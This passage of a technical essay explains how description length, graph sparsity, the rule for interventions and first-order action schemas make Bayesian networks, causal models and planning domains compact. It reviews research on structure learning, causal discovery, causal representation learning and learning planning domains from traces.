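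*On the Number of Samples Needed to Learn the Correct Structure* (2012) explains that, as the number of samples N grows, the graph that scores best on this criterion is almost certain to be the one with the fewest parameters among those that can represent the true distribution exactly. *Learning the Finer Things* also reports that Liu and colleagues (2012) compared four scores and found MDL the best at recovering known networks when there was enough data.

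### Few parents, few examples

A sparse graph takes less data to fit because each of its tables has few rows. In ALARM, the variable for catecholamine (a group of stress hormones) has four parents with 54 combinations of values. A thousand patient records give an average of about 19 examples per combination. The same records could fill at most a thousand of the 17 quadrillion cells in the full table.

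*Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016) gives the number of examples needed to learn a distribution over n binary variables with at most d parents each. Learning it to within an error of ε takes about 2<sup>d</sup>n/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do substantially better. Allowing one more parent per variable therefore doubles the data required, as does doubling the number of variables. The learner does not need to know the graph, because it can fit a candidate distribution to every possible graph and run a tournament among the candidates, although this takes far too long in practice.

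Sparsity also helps in recovering the graph itself. *Information-theoretic limits of Bayesian network structure learning* (2016) proves lower bounds on the number of examples this requires. For m variables, the bound grows roughly as m for dense graphs, but only as k log m for sparse graphs with at most k parents per variable.

The 2<sup>d</sup>n result applies to a learner that knows the limit on parents in advance, which is a restriction bias. MDL has a preference bias, since it allows any graph but penalizes parameters. Friedman and Yakhini prove a much weaker guarantee for MDL. The number of examples in their bound grows with the number of cells in the full joint table, even when the true graph is sparse. They warn that the bound may not be tight, so it does not show that MDL needs that many examples.

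### What the sparsest graph identifies

The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent once we know B. With binary variables, each graph needs five parameters. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same v-structures, in which two unconnected variables both have edges pointing to a third, as in A → B ← C. With only observations of the variables, we cannot use fit or length to determine which of several equivalent graphs shows the true direction of cause and effect.

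Sparse graphs leave more edge directions undetermined than dense ones. In *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) study random graphs in which the average number of edges per variable stays fixed as variables are added. They prove that the number of graphs equivalent to a typical one grows almost exponentially with the number of variables. If graphs are instead drawn uniformly from all possible graphs, nearly all are dense, and the average number of equivalent graphs stays below a constant.

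The proof uses pairs of variables in which one has no parents and is the other's only parent. Reversing the edge in such a pair gives an equivalent graph. If a graph has k such pairs with no variables in common, we can reverse any combination of their edges, so there are at least 2<sup>k</sup> equivalent graphs. Sparse graphs contain many such pairs.

Without further assumptions, we can therefore learn at most the right equivalence class from observations alone. Raskutti and Uhler (2013), in *Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations*, worked out when choosing the graph with the fewest edges finds that class. Their algorithm has three steps.

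1. Take every possible ordering of the variables.
2. For each ordering, draw an edge from an earlier variable to a later one unless the two are independent given all the other variables that come before the later one. The resulting graph always fits the distribution.
3. Return the graphs with the fewest edges.

With unlimited data, the algorithm finds the true graph's class if and only if the true graph has fewer edges than every graph that fits the distribution but belongs to another class.

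This condition is weaker than faithfulness, the usual assumption in the field that the distribution contains no independences except those the true graph implies. Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel out. In an example from Forster and colleagues, IQ affects both a person's choice of school and their chance of a Nobel Prize. The school affects networking skills, which also affect the chance of a prize. Among laureates, people with weaker networking skills tend to have higher IQs, since something must have made up for the weakness. This lowers the correlation between IQ and school choice, while the direct influence of IQ on school choice raises it.

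If the two effects cancel exactly, the data contain an independence that the true graph does not imply, and no graph is faithful to them. Choosing the graph with the fewest edges among those that fit still finds the true graph's equivalence class, because the true graph has four edges and every fitting graph outside that class has at least five. Raskutti and Uhler use a graph of the same shape to prove that their condition is strictly weaker than even a relaxed version of faithfulness.

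Forster and colleagues call the rule of choosing the fewest edges *frugality*. They defend it by arguing that each missing edge corresponds to one basic independence, which data could refute, and that all the other independences in the graph follow from these, so the sparsest graph rules out the most. Any graph that is faithful to the distribution is also among the sparsest, so frugality succeeds whenever faithfulness holds. It also succeeds in some cases where faithfulness fails.

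But frugality can also select a false graph, as an example from Hesslow (1976) shows. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly. They also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, pills and thrombosis are independent. The true graph has three edges, but a graph with only two, in which pills and thrombosis both cause pregnancy, fits just as well. With binary variables, the false graph needs six parameters and the true one seven. The shorter model predicts outcomes for new patients from the same population as well as the true one does, but it gets the causes wrong. Assuming faithfulness would lead to the same mistake.

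Exact cancellations may be rare, but near cancellations look much the same in a finite sample. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) finds that assuming there are no near cancellations can be quite restrictive, even with three variables.

Frugality and MDL can also disagree, because frugality counts edges and MDL counts parameters. Wai-yin Lam constructs a distribution over four binary variables and one three-valued variable. The sparsest graph that fits it needs 37 parameters, while a graph with more edges needs only 35. With enough data, BIC selects the denser graph. This conflict cannot arise in linear models with Gaussian noise, where each edge adds exactly one coefficient. Geffner's claims about sparse graphs and about representation size usually favor the same model, but not in cases like Lam's.

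### Sparsity in practice

Finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Raskutti and Uhler's algorithm found the correct connections more often than competing methods in simulations with up to eight variables, but it must examine every ordering of the variables, which means 40,320 orderings for eight variables and over 3.6 million for ten. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (Deng and Aragam, 2025) replaces this search with gradient-based optimisation, the kind of method used to train neural networks. Deng and Aragam prove, without assuming faithfulness, that any global minimum of their objective gives the sparsest graph that fits. The theorem does not guarantee that the optimiser will reach a global minimum, but a faster two-stage version outperformed existing methods in their experiments.

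*Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) notes that a prior that gives every graph equal probability puts almost all its weight on dense graphs, so having no preference among graphs is itself a strong bias. The paper's alternative prior divides a graph's weight by n for each edge, where n is the number of variables. Each edge then adds log<sub>2</sub> n bits to the description length, or about 5.2 bits for a network the size of ALARM.

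A preference for small models cannot make up for missing data. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) tests structure learning on six synthetic networks with many values missing from the data. It measures success by F1, which is 1 when a learner finds every edge with the right direction and adds no false ones. Searches without background knowledge had an F1 of about 0.03, although they used a Bayesian score that, like BIC, penalises unnecessary parameters. With a prior that indicated which edges were likely, the best methods reached about 0.93 when 10% of this background knowledge was noise, and nearly 0.9 when 30% was. A different search method with the same prior reached only about 0.33. In this experiment, knowledge of the subject helped far more than a general preference for small models.

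When some variables are unmeasured, assuming that the sparsest graph is correct may no longer be weaker than assuming faithfulness, according to *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026).

### Patterns that a graph cannot shorten

Some simple rules have no compact network without extra variables. Forster and colleagues describe a bell that rings when two fair coins show the same side. With ten coins and a bell that rings when the number of heads is even, the rule can still be stated in one line, but the bell depends on all ten coins, so its table has 1,024 rows. Adding variables that record whether the number of heads so far is even cuts the network from 1,034 parameters to 46, because each variable then has at most two parents. A learner given data on only the coins and the bell would have to construct those variables itself.

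Another kind of regularity is context-specific independence, which holds only for certain values of a variable. Suppose an alarm has five binary parents, one of which is its power switch. When the switch is off, the other four make no difference. The standard table still has 32 rows, while a language that can express "if the switch is off" needs only 17 numbers, one for off and 16 for on. *Learning the Finer Things* applies MDL to models that describe dependences between particular values instead of whole variables.

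A plain Bayesian network also has a fixed list of variables. To monitor two unrelated patients, ALARM would need 74 variables and 1,018 parameters, and the second half would be a copy of the first. A person can copy one patient's tables for another, but the language cannot express that they hold for every patient. Geffner points to first-order languages for probabilistic models, in which one can write such a table once for all objects of a kind.

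## How the meaning of interventions shortens a causal model

A Bayesian network describes a single joint distribution, which holds only while nobody interferes with the variables. If someone walks down a street closing people's umbrellas, the distribution changes, and the network alone does not determine the new one. A causal model adds a rule for calculating it, so one short description covers a separate distribution for every possible intervention, including those nobody has tried.

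### The rule

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues define a structural causal model by a graph without cycles and one assignment for each variable:

X<sub>i</sub> := f<sub>i</sub>(PA<sub>i</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>)

PA<sub>i</sub> stands for the parents of X<sub>i</sub>, which are now its direct causes, and U<sub>i</sub> is random noise. The noise terms are independent of each other, which amounts to assuming that the graph leaves out no common cause. Averaging over the noise gives the table P(X<sub>i</sub> | PA<sub>i</sub>), called the mechanism of X<sub>i</sub>. The tables and the graph are enough to predict the effects of interventions. We need the functions only for counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who had heart failure would have avoided it by taking up exercise a year earlier.

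The intervention do(X = x) sets X to x from outside. To predict its effects, drop X's own mechanism and keep all the others. For an intervention on X<sub>k</sub>, this gives the truncated factorisation:

P(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> | do(X<sub>k</sub> = x)) = product of P(x<sub>i</sub> | pa<sub>i</sub>) over all i ≠ k

The formula applies to combinations in which x<sub>k</sub> = x, and all other combinations have probability 0. If an intervention fixes several variables, we drop one factor for each.

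Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a neighbour's umbrella is open on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Seeing the umbrella open raises the probability of rain to 79%. If we open it ourselves, we drop P(umbrella | rain) from the formula and keep P(rain), so the probability of rain is still 30%.

### Counting what one model covers

We can leave each of ten binary variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1. That makes 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 cases, each with its own distribution. If an intervention fixes k variables, describing the distribution of the rest takes 2<sup>10−k</sup> − 1 numbers. Adding these up over all the cases gives 4<sup>10</sup> − 3<sup>10</sup> = 989,527 numbers.

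A causal model needs only its graph and one table per variable. The rule for interventions and the sparsity of the graph both shorten the description, and we can separate their effects by counting the numbers needed with and without each.

| | Every distribution stored separately | One causal model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 989,527 | 1,023 |
| At most two parents per variable | up to 325,863 | up to 35 |

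The lower left figure gives each intervention its own sparse network, with tables only for the variables it leaves free and rows only for the parent values that remain possible.

Geffner credits the compactness of causal models to "the language and semantics of interventions", and these counts support that. The rule shortens the description by a factor of about 970 even when the graph is complete and has no sparsity to exploit, and by a factor of about 9,300 when the graph is sparse. Sparsity alone shortens it by a factor of only about three.

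The saving matters only for predicting interventions. For observations alone, a causal model is exactly as long as the Bayesian network with the same graph. The short description can also be wrong. Reversing the edge between rain and umbrellas gives a model of the same length that fits the same observations, but it predicts that opening an umbrella raises the probability of rain to 79%.

If the graph is right, though, its tables are reusable parts. Each one applies unchanged in the 19,683 cases that leave its variable alone. A learner with the right graph and tables can therefore predict the other 59,048 distributions after observing only the one without interventions. This structural generalisation follows from the meaning of the language, much as it does in planning, where actions are interventions on states.

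### When only one mechanism changes

Many changes alter a mechanism without fixing a variable's value. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places colder is the same. If a model stores P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude), we only have to change P(altitude) when we apply it to the other country, whereas we have to change both parts of a model that stores P(temperature) and P(altitude | temperature).

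The umbrella example shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose the weather changes and it now rains on 60% of days. The causal model stores three numbers and has to update one of them. In the reverse model, all three change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| P(open) | 34% | 58% |
| P(rain given open) | 79% | 93% |
| P(rain given closed) | 5% | 14% |

Suppose A causes B and each has N possible values. The causal factorisation, P(A)P(B | A), and the reverse one, P(B)P(A | B), both take N² − 1 numbers, so neither is shorter before a change. If only P(A) changes, the causal factorisation updates N − 1 numbers and the reverse one updates up to N² − 1. With N = 10, that is 9 numbers against up to 99. The advantage almost disappears if P(B | A) changes instead, because the causal factorisation then updates up to 90 numbers, against up to 99 for the reverse one.

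### Adaptation speed as a clue to causal direction

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) used this count to identify which variable is the cause. They generated data in which A caused B and each variable had ten possible values, then trained one model for each causal direction. The two models predicted new data from the same distribution equally well. They then replaced P(A) with a random new distribution and updated both models after every new example.

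Across 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and eventually both models predicted equally well again. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a short proof. If a model has learned a mechanism correctly and that mechanism hasn't changed, the updates to the mechanism's parameters are zero on average, so only the changed mechanism needs relearning.

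They then built a learner that starts by assigning equal probability to both directions. After each change of distribution, it raises the probability of the direction whose model better predicted the new examples as they arrived. The probability of the correct direction approached 1 within 500 such episodes. The learner scores each model by the accumulated negative log-probability of the new examples, which is the length of a code for them. It therefore favours the direction that gives new data the shorter description, given what each model has already learned.

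In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) found that counting parameters is an incomplete explanation. Standard guarantees for gradient descent, the training method used here, typically depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to change. For variables with K values, Le Priol and colleagues proved that after a change to the cause, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal one.

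Changes to the effect can favour the wrong model, which reverses cause and effect. In this analysis, such an intervention draws the effect from a new distribution that no longer depends on the cause. Whether the causal model then has a shorter distance to move than the reverse model depends on the old tables and the new distribution. In experiments with K = 20 and tables drawn uniformly at random, the reverse model adapted faster after these interventions. The causal model still adapted faster on average over equal numbers of changes to the cause and the effect, because its lead after changes to the cause was larger.

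The uniform tables also made the test easier than it looks, because they leave traces of the causal direction in the original observations. Le Priol and colleagues repeated the experiment with tables drawn in a way that removes those traces. The causal model then had only a slight lead after changes to the cause, and neither model had a consistent lead after changes to the effect.

These failures concern gradient descent more than description length. In a language with a rule for interventions, we can describe the change to the effect by replacing P(effect | cause) with one new distribution, which takes 19 numbers when K = 20. The learners did not know which variable had changed, so all 20 rows of the causal model's table had to change until they matched. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) again found that causal models adapted slightly faster, with updates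 concentrated in the parts that the intervention had affected.

### Mechanisms that share no information

Both directions need N² − 1 numbers, but the numbers themselves may have a shorter description in one direction. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, propose a principle based on Kolmogorov complexity, written K below. A causal graph is acceptable only if

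K(P(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub>)) = K(P(X<sub>1</sub> | PA<sub>1</sub>)) + … + K(P(X<sub>n</sub> | PA<sub>n</sub>))

up to a constant. In words, the shortest description of the whole distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the mechanisms. If knowing one mechanism helped to shorten another, the separate descriptions would repeat some information and the sum would be too large.

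In their example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve with centre μ + λX and width σ. If X causes Y, the description needs μ, λ and σ once each, all in P(Y | X). If Y causes X, P(Y) has two humps and also needs μ, λ and σ. P(X | Y) is then an S-shaped curve that depends on μ and λ/σ², so those two quantities appear again. If each quantity takes 10 bits, the causal direction needs 30 bits and the reverse needs 50.

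Janzing and Schölkopf imagine a source that produces values of the cause and a machine that turns them into values of the effect. If Y were the cause, the machine would have to match the source by coincidence. If the machine's S-curve had any other position or slope, the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves.

The principle also excludes exact cancellations, as in the example of birth control pills and thrombosis. When two effects cancel exactly, we can calculate one number in the tables from the others, so the tables share information. The principle would therefore reject the true graph if two of its effects happened to cancel exactly.

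For two variables, choosing the wrong causal direction can at most double the total description length, again up to a constant, because the joint distribution determines each of the two parts. The saving from choosing the right direction is small compared with the saving from the rule for interventions. It is also hard to measure, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and finite data never determine a distribution exactly. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) acknowledges that this makes it hard to give the principle empirical content. Practical methods replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure, and their conclusions depend on which measure they use.

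### Whether changes affect few mechanisms

How much a causal model shortens the description of a change in conditions depends on how many mechanisms change at once. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that mechanisms do not influence one another and that knowing one gives no information about the others. From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. In a non-causal factorisation, the same change may affect most of the factors.

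In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) used the idea to choose among graphs that fit observations equally well. Their method takes data sets from several environments, such as different experimental conditions. For each candidate graph, it compares every pair of environments and counts the tables that differ. They proved that no graph has a lower count than the true one. In effect, the method looks for the graph that needs the fewest replacement tables to describe all the environments.

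Other graphs may tie with the true one unless the changes are sparse enough to distinguish them. Suppose ten graphs fit the observations equally well and each mechanism has a 50% chance of differing between two environments. If the learner can detect every difference, the theorem guarantees a 95% chance of finding the true graph from 38 environments. If the chance of a difference is 10% or 90%, the same guarantee requires 114 environments. The learner needs more environments at 10% because there are few changes to learn from, and at 90% because the true graph is harder to tell from the others when nearly every mechanism changes.

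Simulations with six variables followed this pattern. The method recovered the whole graph when given enough environments and perfect detection of changes. A standard method that pooled all the data learned no more edge directions than it could have from a single environment.

Perry and colleagues also tested their method on real measurements of 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. They took the accepted connections as given and used the count to choose their directions. Most of the directions matched the accepted ones, and the exceptions were connections whose direction other researchers also dispute. This is mild support for the hypothesis, because it comes from a single data set and the connections were given in advance. The simulations show only what sparse changes would make possible, since the experimenters decided how many mechanisms to change. Perry and colleagues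 call the claim "a *hypothesis* regarding causal systems, not a fact".

### When nobody has named the variables

All the counts so far depend on someone having already listed the variables. A camera records pixels, and the rule for interventions isn't useful for setting a single pixel. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover both the causal variables and their graph from such raw data. In an early attempt by Bengio and colleagues, the learner received two mixtures of A and B and had to find the one angle that separated them. It succeeded, but real images are not mixtures with a single unknown number.

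Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three more ambitious methods on a real device in which a light shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. The brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters determine the picture. The experimenters set these five inputs, so they knew the right answer.

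None of the methods recovered the inputs consistently. One received 60,000 images, including sets in which the experimenters had intervened on each input in turn. The correlation between its variables and the true ones averaged 0.285, where 1 would be perfect. The same method reached 0.891 on noise-free simulated images of the same device, so ordinary camera and light noise was probably enough to make it fail. The other two methods did about as badly on simulated data as on real data. A network trained with the right answers could recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. The test doesn't cover assumptions about how causal variables influence one another, because the experimenters chose those relationships.

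RNA interference reduces a gene's activity, but typically weakens the gene's dependence on its usual causes without removing it. Experimenters also may not know everything an intervention has affected. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that a learner can still recover the full causal graph in such cases, even when interventions change several unknown variables at once. Their theorem assumes particular forms of noise and sufficiently varied environments. For ten variables with 15 direct statistical dependences between them, it requires more than 36 environments. Each recovered variable may remain mixed with some of its parents.

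Experiments have succeeded in simpler settings. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports recovering the exact graph over four hidden variables from 10,000 simulated images of balls and a seesaw. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers more realistic simulated scenes with known causes, because earlier tests were either very simple or had no known right answer. Finding a graph is easier when the variables have already been measured. *CDFM* (2026) describes a model that was trained only on artificial causal systems and performed well on measurements from the same kind of light device and on 95 real cause-and-effect pairs.

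Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, list six assumptions behind the strongest general guarantees:

- each intervention changes exactly one variable;
- it cuts that variable off from its causes completely;
- interventions come in matched pairs on the same variable;
- the two interventions in a pair have sufficiently different effects;
- samples are independent;
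- the learner knows how many variables there are.

They replace the first four assumptions with weaker ones and prove a weaker result. The learner can separate the block of variables that the interventions affect from the others, but it may not be able to separate the variables within the block. The method kept much of the information about the block in a simulated test that involved estimating a robot's pose from images and also violated the last two assumptions.

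A learner that recovers only a block of variables, and not the separate variables in it, loses part of the saving. If it knows three binary variables separately, it can leave each one alone or fix it at either value, which makes 27 options, and the truncated factorisation covers them all. If it can treat the three only as a single variable with eight values, it can leave the block alone or set the whole block, which makes nine. It cannot express the other 18 interventions, which fix one or two of the variables and leave the rest to their usual causes.

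## How action schemas describe unlimited planning problems in a few rules

Like a Bayesian network, a causal model has a fixed list of variables, so it has no tables for a new object. Planning languages avoid this limit because their rules refer to objects in general. A few rules can therefore describe every problem of a given kind, however many objects it contains.

### Domains and instances

The predicate in(p, x) means "package p is in cell x". Replacing its variables with named objects gives an atom, such as in(package 2, cell 7), which is either true or false. A state is the set of atoms that are currently true.

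An action schema's preconditions must be true before the action, and its effects list the atoms that the action makes true or false. All other atoms keep their values. The corridor with packages is a small case of a standard test problem called Delivery, which needs three schemas. Bonet and Geffner give them in roughly this form in their 2026 tutorial:

| Schema | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
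| move(x, y) | at(x), adjacent(x, y) | at(y), not at(x) |
| pick(p, x) | at(x), in(p, x), handempty | holding(p), not in(p, x), not handempty |
| drop(p, x) | at(x), holding(p) | in(p, x), handempty, not holding(p) |

A planning problem has two parts. The domain contains the schemas and predicates, and the instance lists the objects, the atoms that are true at the start, and the goal. Facts about which cells are adjacent belong to the instance because they differ from grid to grid. A predicate that no action changes, such as "adjacent", is called static.

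Substituting objects for all of a schema's variables gives a ground action, such as pick(package 2, cell 7).

### What the variables save

A 5-by-5 grid with five packages and an agent that can hold one package at a time has 292,968,750 possible states. When the agent's hand is empty, the agent and the five packages can each be in any of 25 cells, which makes 25<sup>6</sup> = 244,140,625 states. When the agent holds one of the five packages, it and the other four packages can each be in any cell, which makes another 5 × 25<sup>5</sup> = 48,828,125.

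The agent can make 80 different moves between neighbouring cells. It can pick up any of five packages in any of 25 cells, and drop them in as many ways, so there are 80 + 125 + 125 = 330 ground actions. We can describe this world in three ways:

| Description | Length |
|---|---|
| A table of every step from one state to another | 1,035,156,250 lines |
| One rule without variables for each ground action | 330 rules |
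| Action schemas | 3 schemas and 80 facts about adjacent cells |

Geffner credits the compactness of planning models to "the language of action schemas and the predicates used in them". For a single problem, the predicates account for nearly all the saving. The rule for moving from cell 7 to cell 8 replaces 11,718,750 lines of the table, because it applies wherever the packages are. Replacing 330 rules with three schemas and 80 facts saves much less.

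The schemas shorten the description much more when they are reused for a second problem. A 6-by-6 grid with six packages has about 91 billion states and 552 ground actions. The same three schemas describe it unchanged, and only the list of objects and facts is new.

Rules without variables do not carry over in this way. In such a language, in(package 2, cell 7) is a single symbol with no internal structure, and could just as well be written X41. Nothing connects it with the symbols for package 3, so the 330 rules do not apply to a sixth package, which would need 50 more.

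Minimising length doesn't help if the language has no variables that stand for objects. In *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, Bonet and Geffner (2019) report first trying to describe states with as few true/false variables as possible. The 5-by-5 problem has 156 atoms that can change, but 29 variables are enough to give each state a different binary number. The searches returned such numberings, known as Gray codes, in which the variables had no meaning. The intended variables appeared only after they switched to a language in which rules and relations apply to many objects.

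### Learning a domain from the shape of a graph

The input to Bonet and Geffner's program is a graph with a node for each state and an edge for each step. The nodes contain no information about the states, and the edges are labeled with at most a type of action. The program has to find a domain and an instance that generate a graph of exactly the same shape, so it has to construct the objects, predicates and schemas itself.

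This program adds the number of different atoms in the schemas to the counts of schemas, predicates and arguments used for the corridor. The arity of a schema or predicate is the number of arguments it takes. In their experiments, Bonet and Geffner allowed at most five changeable predicates with up to two arguments each, and schemas with up to three arguments.

The search has two levels. The outer level chooses a value for each of these numbers. The inner level writes a logical formula that has a solution only if some domain of that size reproduces the graph, and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. The unknowns in the formula include which atoms are preconditions of which schema, which schema each edge belongs to, and which atoms are true in each state. The formula requires that:

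- the preconditions of an action are true at the start of its edge, and its effects are true at the end;
- atoms that the action doesn't affect keep their values;
- any two nodes differ in at least one atom;
- every ground action whose preconditions are true in a state has an edge leaving that state.

The last condition excludes domains that allow too much. Without it, a schema with missing preconditions could still account for every edge in the graph.

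One test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks and three pegs, its graph has 27 states and 78 edges, all with the same label. The size limits allowed 6,390 combinations of numbers, and Bonet and Geffner tried 639 of them at random. The solver proved 614 impossible, ran out of time on 24, and found a domain for the remaining one after 28 minutes.

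That domain has a single schema, which moves disk d from one place to another. It requires d and the destination to be clear, and both places to be bigger than d, so pegs behave like very large disks. The same schema reproduced the graphs for four disks and for four pegs, and Bonet and Geffner state that it is correct for any number of disks and pegs.

Although they describe the task as finding the simplest domain, their program only limited the size and did not rank the solutions. They expected more compact domains to be more likely to generalise, but left open when this would hold.

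### When the simplest model is too simple

*Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) made the preference for small domains explicit. It replaced the thousands of separate SAT problems with at most ten runs of a solver that can also optimise. The solver first minimises the total arity of a domain's schemas, then breaks ties by minimising the total arity of its changeable predicates, then that of its static predicates, and finally the number of true atoms needed per state.

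This ranking sometimes produced a more compact but stranger version of the Hanoi domain. One learned predicate, p(x, y), means "y is on x" when x and y are different objects, and "x is clear" when they are the same. Merging the two meanings saves a predicate, and the domain still generalises, but its parts no longer match the concepts a person would use.

The simplest domain also failed to generalise when the training problem was too small. In Blocksworld, where the actions stack and unstack blocks, the solver found a domain from the graph for three blocks and proved that no simpler one fitted, but this domain failed on larger problems. In a version without a robot arm, the simplest domain for four blocks worked on larger problems.

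Rodriguez and colleagues then hid parts of the graphs. They ran a random walk until it had covered a given share of the edges, and gave the learner those edges and the number of unexplored edges leaving each visited state. The table shows how many of ten runs produced a domain that also worked on larger problems.

| Share of edges seen | 4-by-3 grid, four types of move | Hanoi, three disks |
|---|---|---|
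| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 9 |

In all ten grid runs with 20% of the edges, the solver proved that its domain was the simplest that fitted, but none of these domains generalised. With more of the graph, the simplest domains that fitted were slightly larger and began to generalise. The same happened in the one-package corridor.

In another experiment, they made some edges noisy, so that the learner could not tell whether a step led to a new state or to one it had already seen. On the grid, all ten runs succeeded even with 80% noisy edges. Hanoi was harder, with four successes at 20% noise, six at 40%, one at 60% and none at 80%. In the Hanoi runs that failed, the solver found no domain at all, rather than one that did not generalise. But the noise was mild, because none of the edges was false.

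### Checking candidate predicates one at a time

SIFT, which checks possible predicates one at a time, learns from action sequences that name every object involved, with no information about the states. In one such sequence, an agent picks up package p in cell a, carries it to cell b, drops it and picks it up again:

pick(p, a), move(a, b), drop(p, b), pick(p, b)

*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* identifies a predicate by the argument positions that affect it. For example, the actions pick and drop both change whether the agent is holding their first argument. An action and its argument positions form an *action pattern*, so the patterns for this predicate are pick[1] and drop[1]. Every set of patterns with the same number of positions is a candidate predicate.

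The test assumes only that actions in the hidden domain never make an atom true when it is already true, or false when it is already false.

1. For each object or combination of objects, list the actions in the sequence that match one of the candidate's patterns. For {pick[1], drop[1]} and package p, the list is pick, drop, pick.
2. Give each pattern a sign, positive if it makes the atom true and negative if it makes the atom false. A pattern has the same sign every time it occurs.
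3. Neighbouring actions on a list must have opposite signs, because an atom that has just become true can only become false next.
4. Reject the candidate if no choice of signs meets these requirements.

The candidate {pick[1], drop[1]} passes when pick and drop have opposite signs. {pick[1]} fails because its list contains two picks in a row, which would need opposite signs. {drop[1]} is also wrong, but it passes because this sequence contains only one drop. SIFT needs a sequence with two drops of the same package to reject it.

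If two sequences are also known to start from the same state, SIFT can apply a further test. The first action that affects a given atom must have the same sign in both sequences, because the atom starts with the same value.

The candidates that pass become the predicates of the learned domain, and their signs give the actions' effects. An atom becomes a precondition if it had the same value every time the action occurred. SIFT reduces the number of candidates by sorting objects into types according to the positions they appear in. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, this cuts the number of two-argument candidates from 16,383 to 12.

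The main theorem is that, for any hidden domain that meets the assumption, SIFT can learn an equivalent domain from some finite set of sequences. The set may have to include information about which sequences pass through the same state. The theorem gives no way to tell when a set is rich enough, and according to the paper, this may be undecidable in general.

In the experiments, SIFT received five random sequences from each of 14 domains. For 12 of the domains, the learned version passed every test on larger problems, accepting the valid actions and rejecting the invalid ones. SIFT needed only five sequences of 200 moves on the eight-tile sliding puzzle, which has 181,440 states, to learn a domain that also worked with 15 tiles. For Delivery, the pass rate was 36% with one sequence, 68% with two, 84% with three and 100% with four.

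SIFT failed in two domains. Its pass rate was 0% in Grid, where an agent uses keys to open locked cells, and 4% in Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes but cannot pull them. Random play in these domains soon gets stuck, so even sequences of 10,000 actions contained too little information. Adding an action that locks cells again in Grid, or one that pulls boxes in Sokoban, raised the rate to 100%. Keeping the original actions but giving SIFT information about which sequences passed through the same states had the same effect.

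In Grid, longer sequences would not have helped, because a sequence can open each lock only once, from one neighbouring cell. Separate sequences therefore can't show that opening the lock from another side has the same result.

### When the data name fewer objects

SIFT's input already contains a lot of information about the domain, because STRIPS requires an action to name every object in the atoms it changes. In the sliding puzzle, for example, moving a tile is written as something like up(tile 7, cell 5, cell 1), although someone watching the player would just see "up".

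*Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner, 2025) uses STRIPS+, an extension of STRIPS in which preconditions can identify objects missing from an action's arguments. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the preconditions of up() are that the blank is in cell z<sub>1</sub>, cell z<sub>2</sub> is above z<sub>1</sub>, and tile z<sub>3</sub> is in z<sub>2</sub>. In any state where the action is possible, exactly one choice of z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub> and z<sub>3</sub> satisfies these preconditions.

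Their algorithm, SYNTH, finds such preconditions one object at a time, adding atoms until exactly one object fits in each state where the action occurred. SYNTH can learn from actions that name fewer objects, but it needs to observe the states, described with the right predicates. Bonet and Geffner report that it learned correct domains in all 14 tests, including Grid and Sokoban.

SIFT invents predicates but needs every object named, while SYNTH finds the unnamed objects but needs the predicates. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, combine them in SYNTH+, which alternates between the two. Predicates that the SIFT step finds help the SYNTH step to identify missing objects, which in turn make further predicates possible. They use four versions of Delivery to show how much the learner must observe:

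| Actions in the data | What else the learner must observe |
|---|---|
| move(x, y), pick(p, x), drop(p, x) | Nothing |
| move(y), pick(p), drop() | Nothing |
| right(), up() and so on, pick(p), drop() | The agent's cell and the layout of the grid |
| right(), up() and so on, pick(), drop() | The same, and any package in the agent's cell |

The last version also requires that no cell ever contains more than one package.

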